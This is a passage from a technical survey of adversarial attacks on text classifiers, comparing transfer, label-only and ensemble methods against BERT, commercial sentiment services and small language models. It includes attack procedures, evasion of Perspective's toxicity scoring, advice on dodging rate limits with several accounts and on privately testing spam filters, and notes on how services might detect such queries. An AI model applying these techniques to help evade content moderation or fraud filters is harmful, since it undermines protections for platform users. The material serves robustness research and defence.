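| MNLI, first sentence | 10.8% | 133 | 0.79 | 11.9% | 44 | 0.68 |

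GBDA left BERT with lower accuracy than BERT-Attack did in every row, but it needed two to three times as many queries on MNLI. The extra queries probably come from failed attacks, which use all 1,000 allowed samples and appear to be included in GBDA's averages. If so, the 8.8% of AG News articles that BERT still labelled correctly would account for 88 of the average 107 queries, and each successful attack would take about 21. On MNLI, the same calculation gives about 14 queries per successful attack on the second sentence and 28 on the first. An attacker could save most of the queries by giving up sooner, but fewer attacks would succeed.

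GBDA performs worse with a substitute's gradients than with the target model's own. With BERT's own gradients, it reduced accuracy on AG News to 2.5% with a similarity of 0.82, even though it could draw only a tenth as many samples as the transfer attack. Guo and colleagues also found that a stronger similarity penalty made the transfer attack use more queries.

One optimised matrix can be used to attack several victims. Without further optimisation, the AG News matrices cut ALBERT's accuracy from 94.7% to 7.5% with 84 queries, and RoBERTa's from 94.7% to 10.7% with 130. All the victims were transformers, like the substitute, so the results don't show how well GBDA would transfer to an LSTM.

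### T-PGD: small steps on a local BERT

T-PGD also combines a substitute's gradients with the victim's labels, but it submits texts during the optimisation instead of afterwards. Yuan and colleagues use a local BERT trained on the attacker's own data. The attack hides one random word to vary the starting point, adds a small random change δ to the token embeddings, and repeats these steps:

1. It turns the altered embeddings into text, using the first 7 to 11 layers of the local BERT, depending on the dataset, and its word-prediction layer.
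2. If the text is new and closer to the original than any text submitted so far, the attack sends it to the victim.
3. If the label flips, the text is similar enough and no word has become its opposite, the attack stops.
4. Otherwise it computes the gradient g on the local BERT and replaces δ with δ + α·g/‖g‖, where α is the step size.

The attack increases the loss L₁ + βL₂. L₁ is the local classifier's loss on the correct label, and L₂ measures how badly the word-prediction layer reconstructs the original text. Since β is negative, increasing the total pushes the classifier towards a wrong label while keeping the text recognisable. Without the second term, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the texts became much less fluent.

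The table shows success rates against BERT and the average rise in GPT-2 perplexity over the original texts.

| Attack | Victim's output used | SST-2 success | Perplexity rise | AG News success | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 85.4% | 480 | 88.7% | 454 |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 90.4% | 379 | 81.3% | 431 |
| GBDA | labels | 57.2% | 186 | 77.7% | 86 |
| T-PGD | labels | 97.0% | 344 | 94.5% | 625 |

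T-PGD also had the highest success rate against RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet on all three datasets in the study, though its lead over BERT-Attack was sometimes tiny. Its fluency was less consistent. On AG News, it raised perplexity more than any other attack against BERT, but against RoBERTa the increase was 285, below BERT-Attack's 308. T-PGD changed one AG News headline from "itunes now selling band aid song" to "the now selling band aid song".

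GBDA did much worse here than in its original experiments, where the transfer version flipped about 91% of BERT's correct labels on AG News. In a test against XLNet on SST-2, it also changed 45% of the words. Different settings may explain this, as they probably explain GBDA's varying white-box results.

T-PGD's weakness is that it needs many queries. Against XLNet on SST-2, it averaged 211 queries, compared with 97 for TextFooler and 67 for BERT-Attack, which succeeded equally often. With a limit of 500 steps, T-PGD used 90 queries and succeeded 89.3% of the time, almost the same as TextFooler. However, T-PGD needed no scores, and at its usual settings it changed 15% of the words, compared with 24% for BERT-Attack.

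Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the substitute's gradient contributed to the attack's success by replacing it with random noise of the same mean and variance. This cut success on SST-2 from 97.0% to 47.5% against BERT and from 94.8% to 56.6% against RoBERTa, so the gradient clearly gives T-PGD a useful direction. But the noise alone still flipped about half the labels, and a random walk is a weaker baseline than a well-organised query-based search.

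In a test with fixed texts, 45.3% of those T-PGD made to fool BERT on SST-2 also fooled RoBERTa, compared with 18.0% of TextFooler's and 11.0% of BERT-Attack's. Particle swarm optimisation, which uses only queries, reached 44.7%, so a thorough search may matter more for transfer than using gradients.

### Teaching a network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip runs a new search for each text. *White-to-Black* avoids this by distillation, which here means training a network, DistFlip, to reproduce HotFlip's behaviour. Given a text, DistFlip predicts which character HotFlip would change and what would replace it.

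The training data came from attacks on a local classifier of toxic comments, trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. HotFlip changed characters in 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 15%. Each change then became a training example, with the text before the change as the input and the position and new character as the answer. This gave between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on how HotFlip searched.

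DistFlip takes 12 milliseconds per change and uses no gradients once trained. The best version learned from a slower search called HotFlip+, which uses gradients to shortlist changes and then tests them exactly.

| Attack | Characters changed per comment | Time relative to DistFlip |
|---|---|---|
| DistFlip | 5.05 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 19 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 39 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 108 |
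| Random changes | 56.0 | not given |

These times don't include preparation. Running HotFlip+ on 13,815 comments takes about as long as attacking 1.5 million comments with DistFlip. DistFlip would save time overall compared with HotFlip at beam width 5 only after about 80,000 comments. DistFlip therefore makes sense for repeated adversarial training or a very large attack, but not for testing a classifier once.

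DistFlip's texts also transferred to Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. The attacker changed 136 toxic comments until the local classifier no longer rated them toxic, without querying Perspective. Perspective's average score for the comments fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of them dropped from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic". Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" in one comment lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.22. The conditions favoured transfer, because the local classifier was trained on comments published by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

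Xu and colleagues also trained a network to rewrite reviews, so that the attack needs gradients only during training. They passed the victim's gradients back through the network, using the same smooth approximation of word choice as GBDA. The trained network took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 for HotFlip and 1 for TextFooler, but its texts transferred no better than those from the other two methods. Texts that cut the LSTM's accuracy to 77.1% left BERT's at 92.6%.

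### Recent attacks search the substitute with scores

The newest transfer results come from attacks that don't use gradients. *SEP-Attack* attacks four local classifiers together. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, replaces more words than the final limit allows, and then restores the original words that matter least. Repeating this ten times with each of four weightings of the classifiers gives 40 candidates. To choose among them, it makes small changes to each candidate and checks whether the classifiers still give the correct label a low score. It then sends the best ten to the victim model.

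The table shows success rates against BERT. "Local TextFooler" runs TextFooler on a group of local models and sends the results to the victim. The last two columns show query-based attacks on BERT itself, and BBA is the Bayesian one.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Local TextFooler, 10 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries | BBA, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 19.1% | 47.1% | 61.7% |
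| AG News | 58.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 27.5% | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 37.4% | 7.1% | 45.4% |

The budget of 100 queries handicaps TextFooler on long texts, because the queries run out before TextFooler has ranked all the words of an average IMDB review. MR and AG News give a fairer comparison, and SEP-Attack still does better there with a tenth of the queries. The difference between SEP-Attack and local TextFooler also shows how much the method of choosing texts matters, even when both attackers have local models.

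*SEP-Attack* avoids gradients partly because different models split text into tokens differently. Using scores avoids this problem because every model can score the same plain text. Attackers can also query their own models as often as they like, so needing fewer queries, the usual argument for gradients, only saves computing time. None of these experiments compares gradient and score-based searches on the same substitute with the same permitted edits.

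*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports success with a substitute that takes far fewer queries to train. The attack, TDOA, uses the victim's labels for just 50 texts. It groups these into three clusters by the meaning of the texts and labels, then trains a small transformer to predict the cluster. For each new text, it swaps the words that most shift the transformer's prediction towards the most distant cluster. On SST-5, a version of the film-review data with five degrees of sentiment, TDOA fooled DistilBERT 50.6% of the time with one query per text and 82.7% of the time with five. TextBugger needed 40 queries to reach 79.1%.

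It's unclear how much the substitute contributes to the attack. Fifty texts in batches of 32 give the transformer only six training updates over three passes, very little for learning a task. In another test, on classifiers that can assign several emotions to one text, Wang and colleagues replaced the substitute with models fully trained on the victim's own dataset, and the attack became much weaker. The five sentiment labels may also be easy to flip, since a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success. Swapping randomly chosen words under the same similarity limit would have been a useful control.

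### Data, architecture and computing time

A low query count can hide a lot of preparation.

| Attack | Substitute | Data used to train it | Local work per text | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | GPT-2 | the victim's task | 1,000 forward and backward passes | up to 1,000 |
| T-PGD | BERT | the victim's task, or a similar one | one forward and backward pass per step | 90 to 211 on SST-2 |
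| DistFlip | recurrent network | 160,000 comments | one short pass per character changed | none |
| SEP-Attack | four classifiers | the victim's task | 21 seconds on AG News, 245 on Yelp | 10 |
| TDOA | small transformer | 50 texts labelled by the victim | not given | 1 or 5 |

Most of these experiments trained the substitute and the victim on the same dataset, which an outsider would rarely have. For sentiment classification, similar data seems to be enough. T-PGD succeeded against an SST-2 classifier 97.0% of the time with a substitute trained on SST-2, 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews and 93.3% with one trained on IMDB. However, the substitute and the victim were both versions of BERT, so they shared an architecture and tokeniser.

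Commercial services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither the training data nor the architecture. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 93.0% against the BERT model trained on Yelp. It still beat the query-based attacks, whose best results with 100 queries were 37.1% on Google and 59.8% on Alibaba. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier can find plenty of labelled reviews, but someone attacking a bank's fraud filter may have no comparable data and would have to query the filter itself for labels.

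These attacks can also take a lot of computing time. GBDA makes 107 queries on AG News, but first runs an optimisation that takes about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes through the substitute. BERT-Attack's 213 queries take 213 forward passes plus some work by its helper model. At four minutes per Yelp review, SEP-Attack would take about 34 hours for the 500 reviews in its test. An outsider facing query fees or a risk of detection may accept that. A developer has no reason to accept it, because the victim's own weights give better gradients than any substitute's.

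## Attacks that see only the predicted label

T-PGD and the transfer version of GBDA need only labels from the victim because a local classifier supplies the gradients. An attacker with no local classifier has to work from the labels alone, and most queries return the label the attacker already knows.

TextFooler's ranking step fails here because, as *LimeAttack* points out, deleting one word rarely changes the label. For the 12-word review about "impossibly contrived situations", all 12 deletions would probably return "negative", so the attacker would use 12 queries without learning which word to change.

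The less certain the attacker is of the answer, the more a query reveals. If there are two labels and an edit flips the label with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. An edit with a 1% chance of flipping the label gives 0.08 bits, and one with a 50% chance gives a full bit. Label-only attackers therefore want to query texts near the decision boundary. Most get there as the Boundary Attack does on images, by starting from an input that the victim already misclassifies.

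### Flipping the label first and repairing the text afterwards

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, brought this approach to text. Their attack takes synonyms from the same kind of embedding table as TextFooler and works as follows:

1. It picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random synonyms until the label flips.
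2. It puts each original word back on its own and notes which restorations leave the label wrong.
3. It restores those words in order of how similar they make the text to the original, stopping before the correct label returns.
4. It improves the remaining substitutes with a genetic algorithm.

The genetic algorithm maximises sentence-encoder similarity, Sim(x, x'), subject to f(x') ≠ y. The attacker can compute similarity locally, so it queries the classifier only to check that the label is still wrong. To mutate a text, the algorithm tries the original word at one position. If that brings back the correct label, it tries up to 50 synonyms and keeps the most similar one that leaves the label wrong.

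One mutation can therefore take 51 queries, and the algorithm runs for up to 100 rounds. *TextLeak* (Hu and Zhan, 2024) reports an average of 368 queries for a simpler search that first finds a promising region of the text and then refines it, about 5.25% of the number a population-based attack needed. This implies that the population-based attack used about 7,000 queries.

The random start produces very poor text. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured what each kind of repair contributes, using 1,000 queries per text against a convolutional network. Each cell gives the share of words changed, followed by encoder similarity.

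| Repair | MR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 39.2%, 0.18 | 31.0%, 0.35 |
| Better substitutes only | 12.6%, 0.74 | 17.2%, 0.73 |
| Restored words only | 11.7%, 0.74 | 3.9%, 0.92 |
| Both | 11.2%, 0.75 | 3.3%, 0.93 |

On long reviews, putting the original words back does nearly all the work. On short ones, either repair is almost enough by itself.

The random start also determines the success rate, because the later steps only improve texts that the victim model already misclassifies. Attacks that share this start therefore succeed equally often. All four attacks that Liu and colleagues compared lowered BERT's accuracy to 1.0% on MR and 2.8% on AG News, and differed only in the quality of their texts.

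### "Gradient-based" attacks without the victim's gradient

Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, replaced the genetic algorithm with what they call gradient-based optimisation. TextHoaxer keeps a single adversarial text x' and represents its changes as a matrix, with one row for each word, holding the difference between the substitute's vector and the original's. At each step it shifts the rows by β times a random direction u, turns the result back into real synonyms to get a new text v, and computes for each word i

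gᵢ = −[Sim(x, v) − Sim(x, x')] / β · uᵢ.

Suppose similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and β is 0.5. Then gᵢ = −0.06uᵢ. The attack steps against g, so it moves in the direction that raised similarity. The attack also penalises long moves and changes to many words.

Every quantity in the formula comes from the attacker's own sentence encoder. The attacker queries the victim only to check that v still gets the wrong label, so g estimates the slope of the encoder's similarity score, not of the victim's loss.

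*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) works around the fact that a gradient can't be computed directly from word swaps. It moves the text close to the decision boundary, estimates a direction from random samples, and looks for a real word in that direction. Later papers class it as gradient-based, but it is a query-based attack because it needs neither the victim model's weights nor a backward pass through it.

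HQA-Attack also estimates a direction from similarity. For each changed word, it tries five random synonyms on the victim and keeps the most similar one that keeps the predicted label wrong. It then compares five neighbours of that word using the encoder alone and averages the differences between their vectors, giving more weight to those that change similarity most. Finally, it picks the synonym closest to this direction that the victim still misclassifies.

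The table shows results against BERT with 1,000 queries, again as words changed and similarity.

| Attack | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 14.5%, 0.63 | 17.8%, 0.61 | 5.6%, 0.83 |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9%, 0.67 | 15.8%, 0.63 | 5.2%, 0.85 |
| LeapAttack | 14.6%, 0.62 | 16.1%, 0.63 | 5.0%, 0.84 |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1%, 0.74 | 11.0%, 0.74 | 3.6%, 0.89 |

HQA-Attack had the best results throughout, although it optimises the same similarity score that the table reports. A simpler method might do as well. The attacker can rank all 50 synonyms by similarity without any queries, then submit them in that order until the classifier gives a wrong label. The first synonym to succeed is the most similar one that works. Liu and colleagues reject searching the whole synonym set because it takes too many queries, but they did not test a search that stops at the first success.

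### LBA: choosing which texts are worth a query

LBA (Guo et al., 2026) begins with the same kind of random start, then explores combinations of substitutes. It can return to any position that the random start changed, whereas the earlier attacks improve one position, keep the result and move on.

In each round it picks one of those positions and a synonym for it at random, which gives a candidate text x'. It compares the candidate with the current text x* and computes an acceptance rate:

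α = min(1, [π(x') · g(x* | x')] / [π(x*) · g(x' | x*)]).

The attack draws a random number between 0 and a constant β. If α is larger than that number, the attack submits the candidate to the victim and makes it the current text, even if the victim labels it correctly. Otherwise it discards the candidate without a query. The search can therefore cross the decision boundary in both directions. LBA keeps the best adversarial text found so far and tries to restore more original words after each success.

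The function π is the product of two scores, A and Q. A rewards positions that have often taken part in label flips. If f(j) counts the flips involving position j, the one just changed, then

A = exp(f(j)) / Σₜ exp(f(t)).

Q measures text quality. It gives a weight of 0.50 to the reduction in changed words since the random start, 0.25 to encoder similarity, 0.15 to grammar and 0.10 to perplexity. The remaining factor, the ratio g(x* | x') / g(x' | x*), depends on similarity and equals exp(Sim(x, x*) − Sim(x, x')).

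Suppose the current text came from changing a position with two recorded flips, and the candidate changes a position with one recorded flip. The ratio of the A scores is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If quality rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the ratio of the Q scores is 1.10. If similarity rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the last factor is 0.95. Multiplying the three factors gives α = 0.38, so with β = 1 the attack would submit this candidate 38% of the time.

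The formula comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. In that method, g is the probability of proposing each move, and the ratio corrects for moves that the sampler proposes more often than their reverse. LBA proposes moves at random and defines g separately from similarity, and its target π changes as the flip counts grow. The usual convergence guarantee therefore does not clearly apply, and LBA is better understood as a heuristic. The flip counts can also dominate the score, because a position with five more flips than another scores 148 times as high.

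The perplexity term is probably misprinted, because as written it rises with the candidate's perplexity, which would reward clumsy text. The code presumably rewards lower perplexity, since shifting weight to grammar and perplexity lowered average perplexity from 228 to 189 when Guo and colleagues tuned the attack.

On MR, 28.8% of the candidates that LBA submitted flipped the label when it used the flip history, compared with 21.8% when it used quality alone. The history also reduced the share of changed words from 16.6% to 14.0%.

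Guo and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT at three budgets for each dataset. The table shows results for the smallest and largest budgets, and its last three columns give words changed and similarity. All three attacks have the same success rate because they share the random start.

| Dataset | Queries | Success | LBA | HQA-Attack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0%, 0.85 | 25.2%, 0.76 | 21.6%, 0.79 |
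| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1%, 0.87 | 14.4%, 0.87 | 15.8%, 0.85 |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3%, 0.85 | 33.7%, 0.72 | 25.4%, 0.79 |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7%, 0.87 | 14.9%, 0.86 | 17.7%, 0.84 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2%, 0.93 | 23.7%, 0.79 | 17.2%, 0.86 |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6%, 0.94 | 12.9%, 0.90 | 11.3%, 0.91 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2%, 0.97 | 17.9%, 0.86 | 14.1%, 0.90 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7%, 0.98 | 10.1%, 0.93 | 8.8%, 0.95 |

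LBA's advantage is largest when queries are scarce. On short texts, HQA-Attack nearly catches up at the larger budgets.

LBA even compares well with TextFooler, an attack that sees scores. With 100 queries on MR, LBA succeeded 93.6% of the time and changed 12.4% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded 51.9% of the time and changed 13.9%. This doesn't show that scores are worthless, because TextFooler rejects any text below its similarity threshold, while LBA has no minimum, and TextFooler is an old method that performs poorly with few queries.

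Some of LBA's successes on MR probably changed the meaning. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts from the smallest budget. It correctly labelled 66.2% of the altered MR reviews, compared with 91.5% of the originals. On IMDB the figures were 91.9% and 93.3%. Ten volunteers labelled texts from the middle budget with similar accuracy, 70.4% on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. In one published example, LBA fooled a language model by changing a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks".

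### Starting from the original text

LimeAttack and PivotAttack avoid the random start. They use their first queries to identify which words matter to the prediction, then change those words until the label flips.

LimeAttack uses LIME to rank words by importance from labels alone, whereas TextFooler ranks them from scores. For a text of n words, it submits n copies, each with several random words masked, because masking several words flips the label more often than deleting one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and ranks the words by the size of their coefficients. It replaces words in that order, using a beam search over 10 texts. Since labels don't show how close each text is to being misclassified, the beam keeps a mixture of the texts most similar to the original, the least similar and some chosen at random.

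Ranking the words made a moderate difference. With 1,000 queries against BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of MR reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random. On SST-2 the figures were 36.5% and 32.1%. With only 100 queries, it beat the best of four earlier label-only attacks by about one to two points on the four classification datasets.

*PivotAttack* objects that LimeAttack scores each word separately, although words often work in combination. Its own method looks for a small set S of words that hold the label in place. The attack keeps the words in S, randomly masks others, and measures how often the label survives:

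p_S = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where z is a masked text that still contains S. It starts with no words and adds one at a time until p_S seems to reach 0.85. In one film review, "great" was not enough alone, but "great" and "character" together were. PivotAttack then replaces the words in S with synonyms.

To avoid testing every candidate set equally often, it treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Each set is a machine, and each query is a play. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on every p_S and queries the sets whose ranking is still in doubt. This search may use up to 80% of the budget.

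At the settings reported in *PivotAttack*, this procedure's guarantee rules out almost nothing, though the paper calls the procedure rigorous. The algorithm is guaranteed to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set whose p_S is within ε of the best. With δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.9, that means at least a 15% chance of coming within 0.9 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reasoning also has a gap, because words that are enough to keep a label may not be necessary for it. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", either word alone might keep the label positive, so replacing only one might not change it.

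The sets helped a little. With 100 queries against an LSTM, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of MR reviews and 16.8% of Yelp reviews, compared with 46.0% and 13.7% when it used random words instead of the chosen set.

PivotAttack's limit on changed words mattered about as much. The limit starts at 10% and loosens when plenty of queries remain. With the limit fixed at 10%, the success rate fell to 47.2% on MR and 14.4% on Yelp, just below the best competing attacks, which reached 48.3% and 14.5%. If those attacks had a fixed 10% limit, the looser limit explains PivotAttack's lead in this test.

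Against BERT, PivotAttack had the highest success rate on three of five classification datasets, including 47.5% on MR, where the next best attack reached 41.3%. It tied on Yelp at 9.7% and came second on Amazon reviews. On Yelp it changed 1.0% of the words, or about one word per review, so it succeeded mainly on reviews where replacing a single word could change the predicted label.

### OASIS: running several attacks in turn

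Different attacks succeed on different texts, so *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three label-only attacks one after another until one succeeds. The attacks share a limit of 1,000 queries, and each starts again from the original text. An attack counts as successful only if it changes at most 10% of the words and keeps a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

The idea resembles AutoAttack for images, except that none of the attacks uses the victim's gradients. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence of HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker on MR with BERT as the local victim, then used it unchanged everywhere else. VIWHard uses a local model to find vulnerable words. TextHacker, like LBA, records which changes have flipped the label.

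They used a genetic algorithm to find the sequence because they considered it impractical to test every one. But seven attacks give only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three. A population of 30 over 10 generations could require more evaluations than that, so an exhaustive search would have taken about as much computation.

OASIS outperformed the best single attack in all 20 combinations of victim model and dataset. Gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points on AG News with an LSTM to 15.8 on SST-2 with a convolutional network, with a median of about 3. Against DistilBERT, OASIS succeeded on 44.8% of SST-2 sentences and 61.2% of Yahoo questions, compared with 43.8% and 55.6% for HQA-Attack alone.

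Chen and colleagues also tested the three strongest single attacks in sequence, starting with HQA-Attack. The sequence succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo questions against a fine-tuned language model, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. This result is hard to explain, because the sequence should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone unless the first attack gets only part of the budget. Chen and colleagues mention no such division in their description of the method.

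### Results on large language models

All four of the recent methods have results on language models prompted or fine-tuned to act as classifiers.

| Attack | Victim | Dataset | Queries | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | GPT-3 | MR | 100 | 61.0% | 4.8% |
| LimeAttack | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | MR | 100 | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| LBA | Llama 2, 7B | MR | 50 | 89.6% | 14.9% |
| LBA | Llama 2, 7B | Yelp | 200 | 63.1% | 12.9% |
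| LBA | Vicuna, 7B | Yelp | 200 | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| PivotAttack | Gemma 3, 1B | MR | 100 | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, fine-tuned | Yelp | 100 | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| OASIS | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, fine-tuned | Yelp | 1,000 | 64.2% | 4.7% |

The models are small or several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Guo and colleagues also report 71.7% success on MR against a model they call GPT-4o. The version they name, GPT-4o-mini-tts, is a speech-synthesis model, so it is unclear which model they attacked.

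*PivotAttack* reports a 93.5% success rate on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, but before the attack that model assigned only 23.7% of the questions to the correct one of ten classes. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 64.0% and cut the attack's success rate to 46.2%.

The last two rows suggest that the query budget matters much more than the method. LeapAttack succeeded on 3.4% of Yelp reviews against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 100 queries in the *PivotAttack* experiments, and on 58.8% with 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

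### One attack, three success rates

Readers cannot rank LBA, PivotAttack and OASIS from their published figures. Several of these papers use LeapAttack as a baseline, but they report widely different success rates for it on MR against BERT with 100 queries.

| Experiments | LeapAttack's success | Limit on words changed |
|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 26.5% | below 10% |
| PivotAttack | 37.6% | about 10%, with some flexibility |
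| LBA | 93.6% | none |

In the LBA experiments, LeapAttack changed 17.0% of the words on average, so many of its successes would have exceeded the 10% limit. LBA changed 12.4% at the same budget, and no published test measures LBA's success rate under a limit on word changes.

Similarity scores also aren't comparable between papers. On MR, TextHoaxer scored 0.67 with 1,000 queries in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 0.84 with 100 queries in Guo and colleagues' experiments, even though it changed more words in the latter. The scores are probably on different scales.

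### Do services really hide their scores?

Papers on these attacks usually call label-only access the realistic setting. Ye and colleagues state in *TextHoaxer* that people who use a model through a commercial interface cannot see its probabilities, and Guo and colleagues make a similar claim about most services, but neither paper offers evidence.

Several major services return scores. Google's Cloud Natural Language gives sentiment as a number from −1 to 1, and the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft give a confidence for each class. Perspective, the target in *White-to-Black*, returns a toxicity score. Liu and colleagues used Google's service to test HQA-Attack as a label-only method, so they must have first reduced its number to a label. With 350 queries per review, HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words and kept a similarity of 0.82 to the original text, compared with 7.2% and 0.76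 for TextHoaxer. Liu and colleagues give no success rate for this test.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker sees only the label when software acts on a prediction without reporting it, as spam and comment filters do. Each query to such a filter is a real message or post, so a moderator may notice someone posting a hundred versions of the same comment. An attacker is better off testing privately where possible, for instance by opening a mailbox with the target's email provider and sending spam to it.

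### What a thousand queries cost, and who might notice

Query fees do little to deter anyone attacking only a few texts. On 2025 price lists, sentiment analysis of 1,000 short texts cost about $1 at Google, after a free allowance, and about $0.30 at Amazon. At Google's price, 50 queries on a film review would cost 5 cents and the full OASIS budget would cost $1. Fees matter more for research, because testing one attack on 1,000 texts with 1,000 queries each would cost up to $1,000.

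Rate limits are also weak. *LimeAttack* reports that Hugging Face's free service typically allows 200 calls a minute, or 1,000 in five minutes. *TextHacker* (2022) notes that a victim can deny access after detecting too many requests in a short period, but an attacker can slow down or use several accounts, and 100 queries would hardly stand out in a business customer's normal traffic.

Similarity between queries is a better sign of an attack than their number. When LBA attacks a 20-word review, most of its queries share at least three-quarters of their words with the original. LimeAttack and PivotAttack also submit texts containing mask or unknown-word placeholders, which ordinary customers rarely send. A service could check each text for placeholders and compare it with recent texts from the same account. The LBA, PivotAttack and OASIS experiments count queries but don't include such a monitor,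 so the risk of detection is plausible but unmeasured.

Liu and colleagues concede that real attackers may not need such carefully made texts, and defend the method mainly as a way to test models and produce training data. A developer doing either already has the scores and weights, so working from labels alone discards useful information. A label-only attack could still help as a check on misleading scores, much as the Boundary Attack exposed the weakness of defensive distillation on images.

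## How people judge the altered texts

Success rates don't measure text quality, so some researchers have asked people to judge the altered texts. The main questions are which label the text deserves, whether it means the same as the original, and whether a person seems to have written it. An attack can do well on one question and badly on another, for example by producing a natural sentence that readers label differently from the original. Researchers usually call an altered text valid if readers still give it the original label.

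### Tests by the attacks' developers

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character changes on 600 news articles, half of them altered. At least three paid crowd workers labelled each article's topic. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on unaltered articles and 85.71% on altered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workers labelled only the topic, so the result doesn't show whether they noticed misspellings such as "mooP".

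Jin and colleagues had two university-educated native English speakers judge 100 texts altered by TextFooler from each of two datasets, MR and SNLI. On MR, the judges gave 92% of the altered sentences the same label as the originals. They rated the grammar at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. They also marked each altered sentence as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original, and the average was 0.91. The results on SNLI were slightly worse, with 85% label agreement and an average similarity of 0.86. The MR sentences came from an attack on an LSTM, which required fewer changes than attacking BERT.

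*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes a beam search guided by the victim model's scores. In samples of 200 altered texts from each dataset, volunteers gave the original label to 77% of the AG News articles and 84% of the MNLI pairs. The paper concludes that most of the changes are imperceptible, but a reader can notice a change and still choose the original label. The volunteers rated the fluency of the altered news articles at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the originals.

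Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with BAE on 100 SST-2 sentences that both attacks had altered successfully. Four annotators labelled the 200 altered sentences as positive or negative without seeing the originals. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's. The difference is only 15 of 400 judgements per attack, so it is weak evidence about which attack is better. More importantly, both figures are below the 50% that random guessing between two labels would average, so the annotators agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier more often than with the original label.

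### Three texts whose label arguably changed

In one MNLI pair that Guo and colleagues present as a success for GBDA, the first sentence describes a man "thinking in circles of worry", and the second says he "got lost in loops of worry". The second follows from the first, and the classifier predicted entailment with 83% confidence. After GBDA changed "worry" to "hell" in the second sentence, the classifier predicted neutral with 95% confidence. Neutral is a defensible answer because a man who worries is not necessarily in hell, but a reader who takes "hell" as a figure of speech might still choose entailment.

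In another pair, the classifier labelled "You're the Desert Ghost" and "You're a living desert camel" a contradiction. After GBDA changed "camel" to "animal", the classifier chose entailment with 51% confidence. Entailment still looks wrong, but contradiction is no longer clearly right, because "animal" is broader than "camel" and so the new sentence is harder to contradict. If the Desert Ghost is a person's nickname, the new sentence might even be true.

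TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The two words are close in meaning in "I had hardly sat down" and "I had just sat down", which may explain why the embedding table gives one as a substitute for the other, but in the review "hardly" expressed the criticism.

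Whether a word swap preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that changing "kid" to "girl" may not affect the sentiment of a sentence, but "a girl is running" does not follow from a sentence about a kid. A swap can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that separates modern from early modern English.

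### Tightening the constraints until readers agree

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler and an older genetic attack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten crowd workers' ratings of each. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that an acceptable attack should average at least 4.

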